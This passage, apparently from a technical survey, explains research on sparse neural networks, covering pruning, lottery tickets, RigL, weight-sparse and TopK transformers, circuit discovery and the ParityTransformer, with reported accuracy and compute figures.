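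However, pretraining cannot remove noise from the outcome, so the newer models should gain least on problems like the Florida one and most on tables where the columns determine the outcome in a complicated way.

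## Sparse weights: from pruned networks to weight-sparse transformers

A network with few connections can predict worse than a dense one either because no setting of its weights does the task well or because training fails to find a good setting that exists. In the first case, developers have to add units or connections. In the second, a better training method could recover the lost accuracy.

For short rule lists, CORELS can prove that no better list exists. The evidence for networks is less direct, because nobody can search all the sparse versions of a network with millions of weights.

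### Pruning a trained network

The oldest evidence comes from pruning, which removes weights from a network during or after ordinary training. Researchers usually delete the weights closest to zero and train the remaining ones a little longer. If the pruned network is still accurate, it shows that a sparse network can be accurate. Frankle and Carbin noted in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that pruning could already remove more than 90% of some networks' weights without harming accuracy.

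On harder tasks, fewer weights can be removed before accuracy falls. Many later experiments use ResNet-50, an image classifier, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that deleting the smallest weights worked at least as well as two more complicated methods. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, list the accuracies of these pruned networks. A dense ResNet-50 classifies 76.8% of test images correctly, compared with 75.6% after pruning 80% of the weights and 73.9% after pruning 90%. Training the pruned networks 50% longer raised their accuracies to 76.5% and 75.2%. At 98% sparsity, accuracy fell to 69%, according to Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*.

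These figures limit how much of an accuracy loss can be due to reduced capacity. At 80% sparsity, some network comes within 0.3 points of the dense one, so reduced capacity accounts for at most 0.3 points. At 98%, it could account for up to about eight points, though pruning may have missed a better network.

A pruned network has many more connections for much of its training than at the end, so its accuracy doesn't show that a network trained sparse from the start could be as accurate.

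### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin asked why nobody trained the small network in the first place. The usual experience was that pruned architectures learned badly from scratch. They suspected that the cause lay in the random values a network's weights have before training, and tested this as follows:

1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, for example the smallest fifth.
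4. Return the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Frankle and Carbin first used a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it learned faster than the dense original. Its accuracy peaked at about 0.3 percentage points above the original's with 13.5% of the weights left, and returned to the original's level at 3.6%. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to drop at 21%.

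They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets, and hypothesised that a dense network with random weights contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values. In small image networks, the winning tickets were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the dense originals. Nearly all the networks fit their training data perfectly, so the sparse ones were more accurate because they generalised better, as one would expect if sparsity reduces overfitting.

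Finding winning tickets takes a lot of training. If each round removes a fifth of the weights, reducing the network to 3.6% of its weights takes about 15 rounds of full training. In larger networks such as ResNet-50, the original starting values don't work. Evci and Gale's group explain that researchers have to return the weights to values from thousands of steps into training. Lottery tickets show that trainable sparse networks exist, but the known way to identify them is to train the dense network first.

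### Where sparse training gets stuck

Evci and Pedregosa's group separated the two explanations more directly. They took the pattern of connections from a pruned ResNet-50 and trained networks with that pattern from scratch, some starting with the dense network's initial weights and others with new ones. Both were clearly less accurate than the pruned network. The pruned network has the same connections, so lack of capacity cannot explain the difference.

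To see what had gone wrong, they measured the training loss of networks that lie between two others. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the lists of weights of two networks, the networks on the straight line between them have weights

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. Between an untrained sparse network and the pruned solution, the loss fell all the way along this line. A downhill route to a good solution existed, but the training algorithm, which sees only the local slope, went somewhere else.

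The straight line from the badly trained network to the pruned one crossed a barrier about as high as the loss of an untrained network. The group then looked for curved routes, adjusting the curve to minimize the average loss along it. When the curve could use only the sparse network's connections, the loss still rose along every route they found. When it could also use the deleted connections, they consistently found routes along which the loss barely rose. Extra connections therefore seem to give training a way around obstacles that would trap a sparse network. The group points out that failing to find a simple downhill curve doesn't prove that none exists, and they studied only one architecture with a fixed pattern of zeros.

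### Moving the connections during training

If a fixed pattern is the problem, training could change which connections exist while keeping their number constant, as RigL does in *Rigging the Lottery*. RigL starts with a random sparse network and trains it normally for 100 steps. It then deletes the smallest 30% of the network's weights and adds the same number of missing connections, choosing those where a small change would reduce the loss fastest. The new weights start at zero. RigL repeats this every 100 steps, replacing fewer connections as training goes on.

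The table gives results for ResNet-50 from Evci and Gale's group. The dense network scored 76.8%. The compute figures are theoretical, exclude multiplications by zero, and are relative to training the dense network once.

| Method | Accuracy, 80% sparse | Accuracy, 90% sparse | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 65.8% | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| Small dense network, similar number of weights | 72.1% | 68.9% | 0.20 / 0.12 |
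| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| Pruning during dense training | 75.6% | 73.9% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% | 1.14 / 0.52 |

At 90% sparsity, the network with fixed random connections is 11 points less accurate than the dense one. Moving the connections and training for longer removes about nine-tenths of this gap without increasing the number of non-zero weights. Most of the accuracy loss in this experiment therefore came from how the network was trained and where its connections were, rather than from sparsity itself.

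How RigL compares with the dense network depends on whether training steps or compute is held equal. RigL reached its best accuracy with five times as many training steps, and a dense ResNet-50 might also have improved with more steps. At 80% sparsity, however, the longer run used only slightly more theoretical compute than the dense network, and the accuracies differed by 0.2 points.

Sparsity lowered accuracy more in MobileNet, a much smaller image classifier designed for phones, which has less capacity to spare. At 90% sparsity, with the longer training, it scored 67.0%, against 72.1% for its dense version. That loss of five points compares with about one for ResNet-50. A wider MobileNet at 75% sparsity, which needed about as many multiplications as the dense original, scored 76.4%, though again with five times as many training steps.

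*No Free Prune* (2024) suggests that, at extreme sparsity, good connections cannot be chosen before training. Its theoretical results point to information-theoretic barriers, since a very sparse network that trains well has to be fitted to the data and cannot be found without training the full network on that data. The paper recommends pruning during or after training. RigL avoids choosing connections in advance by using the data to guide every change.

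### Sparsity at larger scale

These image experiments provide little evidence about how sparsity's effect on accuracy changes as models and datasets grow. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar and colleagues (2023) used transformers for images and text to fit a formula that predicts loss from the sparsity, the number of non-zero weights and the amount of training data. They found that for a fixed number of non-zero weights, the best level of sparsity rises with the amount of data, so a larger, sparser network performs better than a small dense one only when there is a lot of data.

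Jin and colleagues (2025) followed this up for language models in *The Journey Matters*. They tried 80 schedules for removing weights during training and found that loss depends on the average number of weights over the whole run, so weights that are later removed still benefit the final model. For example, a model with a billion weights for the first half of training and 200 million for the second half has an average of 600 million. It should predict about as well as a dense model with 600 million weights, although it ends up a third of that size.

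### Losses on rare classes

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) compared image classifiers before and after pruning to find losses that average accuracy hides. Networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but disagreed on a small set of images. Pruning hurt accuracy most on unusual examples and on kinds of image that were rare in the data.

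ImageNet's test images are divided equally among 1,000 classes. If pruning lowered accuracy by 20 points in ten classes and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. The gap between the dense ResNet-50 and RigL's 80% sparse version, trained for longer, is also 0.2 points, which could reflect a trivial loss in every class or a serious loss in a few.

The pattern fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where a sparsity penalty removed only the least important features. A network without enough capacity for every feature can lower its average loss most by keeping the common ones.

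### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Pruning researchers mostly wanted to make networks smaller and faster. To make networks understandable, Gao and Rajaram's group at OpenAI made them much sparser, with about one non-zero weight in 1,000. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

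Most of the models have eight layers, are 2,048 channels wide and process up to 256 tokens at a time. The group trained them on Python code that versions of GPT-4 had generated. Of this code, 10 billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary code.

After each AdamW update, training keeps only the largest weights in every matrix, as described earlier. The limit tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Other details turned out to matter:

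- Sparser models need larger steps. The group multiplies the learning rate by 1/√L0, so a model with a hundredth of the non-zero weights gets a rate ten times as high. Without this change, starting dense and becoming sparse gradually brought no benefit.
- Training avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four connections, because a neuron that loses too many may stop doing anything.
- One part of the model stays dense. It is a table that records which tokens tend to follow each token, which is easy to understand and frees the sparse weights for harder patterns.

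The group also tried penalised on-off gates, like those Draye and colleagues used for attention links, but these gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

All this suggests that some of the accuracy loss still comes from training. The group reports that its procedure leaves many neurons dead and probably doesn't explore different patterns of connections efficiently. Starting with a dense network helps a lot, which also fits the finding by Evci and Pedregosa's group that extra connections offer a way around barriers.

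### How the team finds circuits

To measure how understandable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds text or a set.

For each task they search for the smallest circuit that can do it. The possible parts, which they call nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. The search works as follows:

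1. Each node gets a mask that is on or off. When the mask is off, the node's activation stays at its average over the training data, so it can no longer respond to the input.
2. Training adjusts the masks and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on.
3. A mask that jumps between on and off has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
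4. The team keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights between the remaining nodes. Like Yan and colleagues, the team also tests whether the circuit is necessary. When they switch off only the circuit, performance on the task collapses.

### The quote-closing circuit

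One circuit determines whether a Python string closes with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps.

In the model's first layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double marks. The other distinguishes between them and is positive for double marks and negative for single marks.

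Ten layers later, an attention head copies the answer to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, then average the "values" from those positions, weighting them more where the query and key match. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.

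As an invented example, suppose the query is 1, and the key is 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The opening mark then receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or about 99%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are zero, the head outputs about +0.99 or −0.99. Later weights turn a positive output into a double closing mark and a negative output into a single one.

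The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The team thinks that with so few connections to check, a researcher might be able to find such a circuit by following them, without knowing the task in advance.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages that channel's output over all the tokens so far. A later head classifies the list as nested when this average is high.

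Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. Understanding this allowed Gao and colleagues to predict when the model would fail. In a text of 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 would tell them apart. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the list would be classified as flat. They found that the complete model did mistake long nested lists for flat ones, as did dense models of similar capability. They could also make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

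These are among the easiest cases. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, too many to trace comfortably without knowing the task. On more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models.

### The frontier between loss and circuit size

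The models with the 16-fold difference in circuit size had similar loss. At a fixed total size, models with smaller circuits make worse predictions. But widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, and leaves each neuron with fewer connections.

A developer can therefore recover the accuracy lost to sparsity by using a larger network. The Pareto frontier moves as models grow, so the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability depends on model size. Longer training helps less, because more training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

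The sparse and dense models also had high losses on much the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models with different random initializations. This is weak evidence that sparsity doesn't harm predictions on some tokens much more than others, although a high overall correlation could still hide a few rare patterns that only the sparse models miss.

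Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. For comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. Barez and colleagues still describe scale and compute as obstacles in their 2026 survey.

### What the extra compute pays for

The team's estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense ones could mean that sparse networks use their weights badly, or only that computers handle zeros badly. Some rough arithmetic suggests that zeros account for much of it. Suppose one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. If the sparse model predicts only as well as a dense one with the same number of non-zero weights, it needs 1,000 times as much compute per token, because the processor also multiplies by the zeros. If it predicts as well as a dense one with ten times as many, it needs 100 times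 as much. On this reckoning the sparse models make reasonable use of the weights they have, but pay for all the ones they lack. (The calculation assumes that both models see the same amount of text.)

Skipping the zeros is difficult because modern processors are fast only at dense computation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. A block can cover 128 by 256 weights. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero and these weights are scattered at random, a block that size contains about 33 of them and is almost never empty. The processor therefore cannot skip whole blocks, and handling the non-zero weights individually requires the slower part of the chip. The team found that this is worthwhile only when less than 1% of the weights are non-zero.

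Tensor Cores can exploit one regular kind of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Doing so at most doubles the speed, and the team usually gained less.

Training also takes extra compute and memory, because the method calculates gradients for the zeroed weights and AdamW stores running averages for each of them. The network is also nearly dense early in training. RigL saves some of this compute by calculating the zeroed weights' gradients only occasionally, and Gao and colleagues think a similar approximation might work for transformers.

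Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. The researchers conclude that their method will not produce interpretable models that match the leading systems.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models may still help to explain dense ones, even if they cannot replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse transformer alongside a finished dense one and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention or feed-forward block, one small network converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back.

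Training rewards accurate conversion, and it also rewards mixed models for giving the same answer the dense model would have given alone. For example, the dense model's first two layers might process a text, a bridge might convert the result, and the sparse model's remaining layers might finish the prediction. This pushes the sparse model to do work similar to the dense model's at each stage, since matching only the final output would not be enough.

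The team then edited the dense model through the sparse one. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they set the sparse unit that encodes the type of quotation mark to the value it takes for single quotes. When they passed this change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True", which needs a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

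Both models in these tests had only four layers, and the team calls the results preliminary. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also applies to a bridged sparse model, since it is one. Its advantage over a sparse autoencoder is that its connections are sparse as well as its activations, so a researcher can follow how one feature produces another.

The team suggests limiting the compute by bridging a large model only on a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests. They also propose training a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, hoping that the circuits in these models resemble those of larger dense models.

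### Replications and cheaper methods in 2026

Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments on short stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (2026). He used three tasks in ordinary English: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

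Drori then found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. No model would have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so the search had evidently combined parts of the model into a new circuit.

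A test with two names showed the same problem. The training prompts for the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those prompts, so it could not have relied on that shortcut.

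Drori blames the search and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. Part of the problem may also come from his decision to set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Gao's group held them at their averages, which he thinks may be more faithful. Still, the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller depends on the same kind of search, so the exact ratio is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a search that finds only mechanisms the model uses. A reader who had met similar problems in related work suggested a stricter test, which deletes random or deliberately difficult subsets of the remaining nodes and requires the circuit to keep working in every case.

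Other groups have started using weight-sparse models in their own research. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes dense and sparse transformers trained under the same protocol, with five levels of sparsity and three random starts. Its main sparse model keeps a quarter of its weights, far more than one in 1,000. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights make sense individually.

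The method of Yan and colleagues, which factorises a trained model's weight matrices, takes the least compute of the alternatives so far. One version needs no text, but it has to treat all possible inputs as equally important, so it uses some of its few connections on inputs the model rarely sees. Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small and report that their circuits typically needed fewer connections than those of a transformer trained sparse from scratch. Like pruning, the method looks for a sparse form of a solution that an ordinary dense model has already found, so it avoids having to search for one with a network that is sparse from the start.

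## Sparse activations and attention in language models

A weight-sparse transformer limits each unit's connections. A developer can instead leave the weights dense and limit how many units are active on each token. If each unit stands for one concept, the active units give a short list of what a layer has detected in the text. Most experiments of this kind change the feed-forward blocks, the wide layers that process each position in the text separately.

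### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried a mild version of this shortly before its work on toy models of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that feed-forward units apply to their weighted sums. The usual choice, GeLU, acts on each unit separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the units in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

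Softmax turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to one, and gives the largest values most of the total. SoLU multiplies each value by its share, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). A single unit with a value of 4 among zeros keeps nearly all of it, whereas four units with a value of 1 each fall to 0.25. SoLU therefore weakens a concept spread over many units much more than a concept that has its own unit. The small values never reach exactly zero, so SoLU approximates sparsity without lowering L0.

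SoLU alone made units much easier to interpret, but a SoLU model predicted only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The capacity argument implies such a loss, because a layer that can't overlap its features can represent fewer of them.

The group then followed SoLU with layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. Loss and benchmark scores returned to roughly the level of ordinary transformers. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the units, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

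Normalisation also allows overlapping features to return. Suppose a concept weakly activates two of four units, giving (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU reduces this to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and normalisation turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). A much stronger pattern, (10, 10, 0, 0), becomes the same four numbers. Later layers therefore receive the weak pattern at full strength, while a researcher who looks at the values before normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues did, sees almost no activation. They found theoretical and experimental evidence that SoLU hides some features in this way, making them even harder to interpret than they would be without SoLU.

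They still considered SoLU a net gain, since people could understand more of the units. But it is weak evidence that a model can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy, because the version that suppressed overlap predicted worse. Some of the overlap returned in the version that predicted well. Barez and colleagues conclude that training may still favor compressing features when only one part of a network is constrained, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

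The group's broader hope resembles Rudin's Rashomon argument. They suggested that many architectures might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse-engineer, so researchers could choose the easiest.

### Width and sparsity in the Sparse Transformer

TopK prevents this because a unit outside the top K outputs exactly zero, and rescaling zero still gives zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used TopK to train 35 small language models and measured how much width makes up for sparsity. All three had also worked on the tests in which sparse autoencoders scored well without finding the right features. They wanted a language model whose features were known in advance, so that they could check such tools against it.

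Their models have five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each feed-forward block computes

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where x is a list of 256 numbers, V_in holds the units' input weights and V_out holds their output weights. The block has 256 × M units, and at most K of them are active on any token. The team trained a model for every combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64, doubling each time) and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Every model read about 4.9 billion tokens.

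A simple formula described the loss of all 35 models fairly well:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active units, K, raises it by about 1%. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3% (a factor of 8^0.015). To offset this, the width has to be about 2.3 times as large (a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038)). Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse transformers may not have to perform worse.

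However, 64 active units is already a strict limit, since at M = 32 it allows fewer than one unit in 100 to be active. The disadvantage of sparsity is larger when the comparison is with a model that has no limit. The team's main sparse model (M = 32, K = 8) needs eight times as many units per layer as the dense model with the same loss (M = 4), 8,192 against 1,024.

The formula roughly agrees with this larger figure. If all 1,024 units of the dense model count as active, going down to eight is a 128-fold cut, and the formula requires 6.8 times the width to offset it. The real cut is smaller, because ReLU sets some of the dense model's units to zero. Under the same assumption, the formula puts the sparse model's loss about a tenth higher than that of a dense model of the same width. As with weight sparsity, the sparse model here performs worse than a dense one of equal size but can catch up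 if it is made larger.

The exponents are rough. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main sparse model, whose actual loss is 1.47. That error is more than half as large as the 3% effect of cutting K from 64 to 8. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the grid doesn't measure how much the loss varies from one training run to another.

Width also cannot grow indefinitely. In the widest models, some units went dead, meaning they stopped responding to any input, even though training regularly reset inactive units. With M = 64 and K = 8, 23% of the units were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main sparse model.

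Extra width also takes compute, even if the processor skips every zero. TopK has to compare all 8,192 units to choose eight, so the sparse block first needs 8,192 × 256, or about 2.1 million, multiplications to compute their values. Computing the output from the eight selected units takes only another 2,048. The dense block with equal loss needs about half a million multiplications in total, so the sparse block needs four times as many, or eight times as many on hardware that doesn't skip the zeros.

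### What the extra width buys

To compare how understandable the units were, the team automatically tested 100 random units from each model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the passages that activated a unit most strongly and wrote a description of the unit. It then judged, from this description alone, which of 20 new passages would activate the unit. Ten of them did, so guessing scores 0.5.

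| Model | Units per layer | Limit on active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 units raised its score by 0.06, and limiting the active units raised it by another 0.20, so width alone explains little of the improvement. The researchers themselves also examined 20 random units from the sparse model and found a recognisable concept in each. For instance, one responds to loud noises and another to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story.

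The dense models in this test also use ReLU, but the zeros ReLU produces without a quota evidently weren't enough to make most units easy to describe.

The comparison still somewhat favors sparse training because it uses the dense models' raw units. Researchers trying to understand a dense model would normally study the features of an SAE instead. A fairer test would compare those features with the sparse model's units at equal loss.

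Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When they set all but 11 feed-forward units to zero, the probability of "eat" stayed at 95% of its original value. When they removed only those 11, the probability fell to a fifth of the original. Early units in the circuit respond to particular words, such as "something", or to a character's hunger, and later ones promote verbs. Reversing and amplifying the hunger unit made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

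Across 16 prompts, the median circuit that kept 95% of the probability had 12 units. Some of these circuits were sufficient to reproduce the prediction but not necessary for it. For one prompt ending in "mirror", three units were enough, but removing them lowered the probability by only a tenth because other units could do the same job.

### Compressing a sparse layer

The sparse model also allowed a more realistic test of superposition than toy networks. The team trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse model's 8,192-unit layers, and it reproduced that layer's output with an error of about 8%. Each sparse unit's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense units, and each dense unit drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense unit combined words for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

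By overlapping its features, a dense layer can therefore compute most of what a layer eight times as wide computes, which is consistent with the eightfold difference in width at equal loss. The experiment shows that such compression is possible and what it looks like. But this dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary dense layer learns the same features in compressed form.

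The team then checked how well post-hoc tools recover known features. Every output of a sparse block is a sum of at most eight fixed directions, one for each active unit, which is the structure that an SAE assumes. Even when the SAE had the right number of latents and the right K, the SAE direction closest to a true one had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both tools therefore only approximated features that sparse training had made directly available. However, the model has only five layers and was trained on children's stories, so its features are mostly simple, and its circuits and its tradeoff between width and sparsity may not carry over to larger models.

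### A cheaper search in the ParityTransformer

A very wide TopK layer is slow because it has to compare all its units, and storing their weights takes a lot of memory. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, designed the ParityTransformer to run faster and use less memory. They trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, much closer in size to practical language models than the Sparse Transformer.

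The ParityTransformer adds a bottleneck layer before every feed-forward block. The bottleneck represents the incoming activations with a few features from a very large set, and passes on only what it can reconstruct from those features. An SAE does something similar to an already trained model, but this bottleneck is part of the model itself, so the feed-forward block can't use any information that the features leave out.

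In an SAE, each feature has a learned direction that the computer must store and load. The ParityTransformer instead calculates each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. All coordinates of the direction have the same magnitude, and the sign of each depends on a fixed selection of the binary digits. The sign is positive if the selected digits include an even number of ones, and negative otherwise. For example, feature 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive, while one that uses the first and third is negative.

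Mack and colleagues chose the selections with a method from error-correcting codes, so that any two directions are nearly at right angles. In the larger model, the cosine similarity between two features is at most about 0.04, so they interfere little with each other. The directions are fixed, and the rest of the network learns what to use each one for.

To avoid comparing all the features, the bottleneck searches in levels:

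1. It scores every feature at the top level, most of which it can do just by reading off individual activations.
2. It keeps the features with the strongest scores.
3. It scores only the "children" of those features at the next level, and again keeps the strongest.
4. Some versions repeat this at a third level.

Suppose 1,000 top-level features have 1,000 children each. If the search keeps ten parents, it scores 1,000 features and then 10,000 children, instead of more than a million features. But it can miss a child that fits the activations well if the child's parent scored badly.

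The search saves a lot of training time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with two levels took 1.22 times as long per training token as an ordinary transformer. A model with plain TopK layers of the same width took 3.15 times as long and had 4.5 billion parameters. The small model with three levels took 2.06 times as long as an ordinary transformer, compared with 16.4 times for its plain TopK equivalent.

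### The training cost at equal loss

The ParityTransformer also learns less from each token. Mack and colleagues compared it with dense models of the same basic design, which they trained until the losses were within 1% of each other. The last row below is the extra text multiplied by the extra time per token.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, dense | 2.13 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens |
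| Training text, ParityTransformer | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Loss, dense | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Loss, ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Training cost relative to dense | about 14 times | about 8 times |

The team estimates an overhead of 8 to 14 times at the larger scale, far below the 100 to 1,000 times that OpenAI's researchers estimated for weight-sparse transformers. The constraints are very different, though, because the ParityTransformer's weights and attention links remain dense.

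The losses match only because the dense models stopped training early. Three billion tokens is very little for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a dense model trained on the same 20 billion tokens should predict distinctly better. The experiment measures how much more compute and text a sparse model needs to match a briefly trained dense one. It doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by training a sparse model with the same compute and text, or whether a sparse model could reach the loss of a fully trained dense one. For developers who already use most of the good text they can find, the extra text could also be harder to get than the extra compute.

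At these matched losses, the main large ParityTransformer did slightly better than its dense counterpart on two standard tests. It scored 38.5% against 37.0% on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 31.1% against 29.3% on LAMBADA, where it predicts a passage's last word. A version with extra training objectives meant to make its features more interpretable had a slightly higher loss and scored 26.4% on LAMBADA. Those objectives may have reduced accuracy, even within this design.

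### Built-in features against SAEs

Mack and colleagues ran the comparison that the Sparse Transformer lacked, between built-in features and those that SAEs found in a dense model of similar loss. The results were mixed. Probes that used a few built-in features scored 0.802, against 0.786 for a TopK SAE and 0.769 for a Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine features together. The ParityTransformer also showed almost no feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature stays silent whenever a more specific one is active. (A feature for animals, for example, might fail to respond to "snake" because "snake" has a feature of its own.)

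However, the SAEs did better on the automated test of whether a feature has a describable meaning, scoring 0.859 and 0.891 against 0.796. The Sparse Transformer's units may therefore have no advantage over SAE features, even though they had one over raw dense units. The scores come from different models and texts, so we can't tell from them how the Sparse Transformer itself would compare.

The ParityTransformer's built-in features worked better than SAE features for changing a model's behaviour. In three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation, changing a prediction took fewer edits to the built-in features. The researchers edited each model at the layer with the most influence on the task, so the edits were sometimes at very different depths. One task also had only about 20 usable prompts per run. When the researchers amplified features to make the models write about a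 chosen concept, the ParityTransformer's text included the concept more successfully and stayed more fluent.

These results suggest that built-in features are better for control than for labelling. This is plausible because the feed-forward blocks have to compute with the built-in features, whereas an SAE's features only have to reconstruct activations.

Training a model around so many features was difficult. In early experiments, up to 90% of them stopped activating. The team reduced this problem by adjusting each feature's score for its usual mean and spread. Putting the bottleneck before attention instead of before the feed-forward blocks gave a similar loss, but the features were harder to interpret.

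### Sparsity for speed

Engineers use activation sparsity to make language models larger without adding much computation, mainly in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small network called a router chooses a few of the parallel blocks, or experts, to process each token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router chooses two, the layer stores 32 times as many expert weights as it uses for that token.

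At equal compute, sparsity that gives a model more parameters per operation generally improves its predictions. It did so at every training budget tested in small language models, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Mack and colleagues cite Krajewski and colleagues (2024), who found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones keeps growing with scale.

This is consistent with the constraint argument. With two of its 64 experts active, the sparse layer has far more weights than a dense layer that uses the same compute, so it isn't a restricted version of that layer. A dense layer with the same total number of weights as the sparse layer could in principle fit the training text at least as well, but it would need about 32 times the compute.

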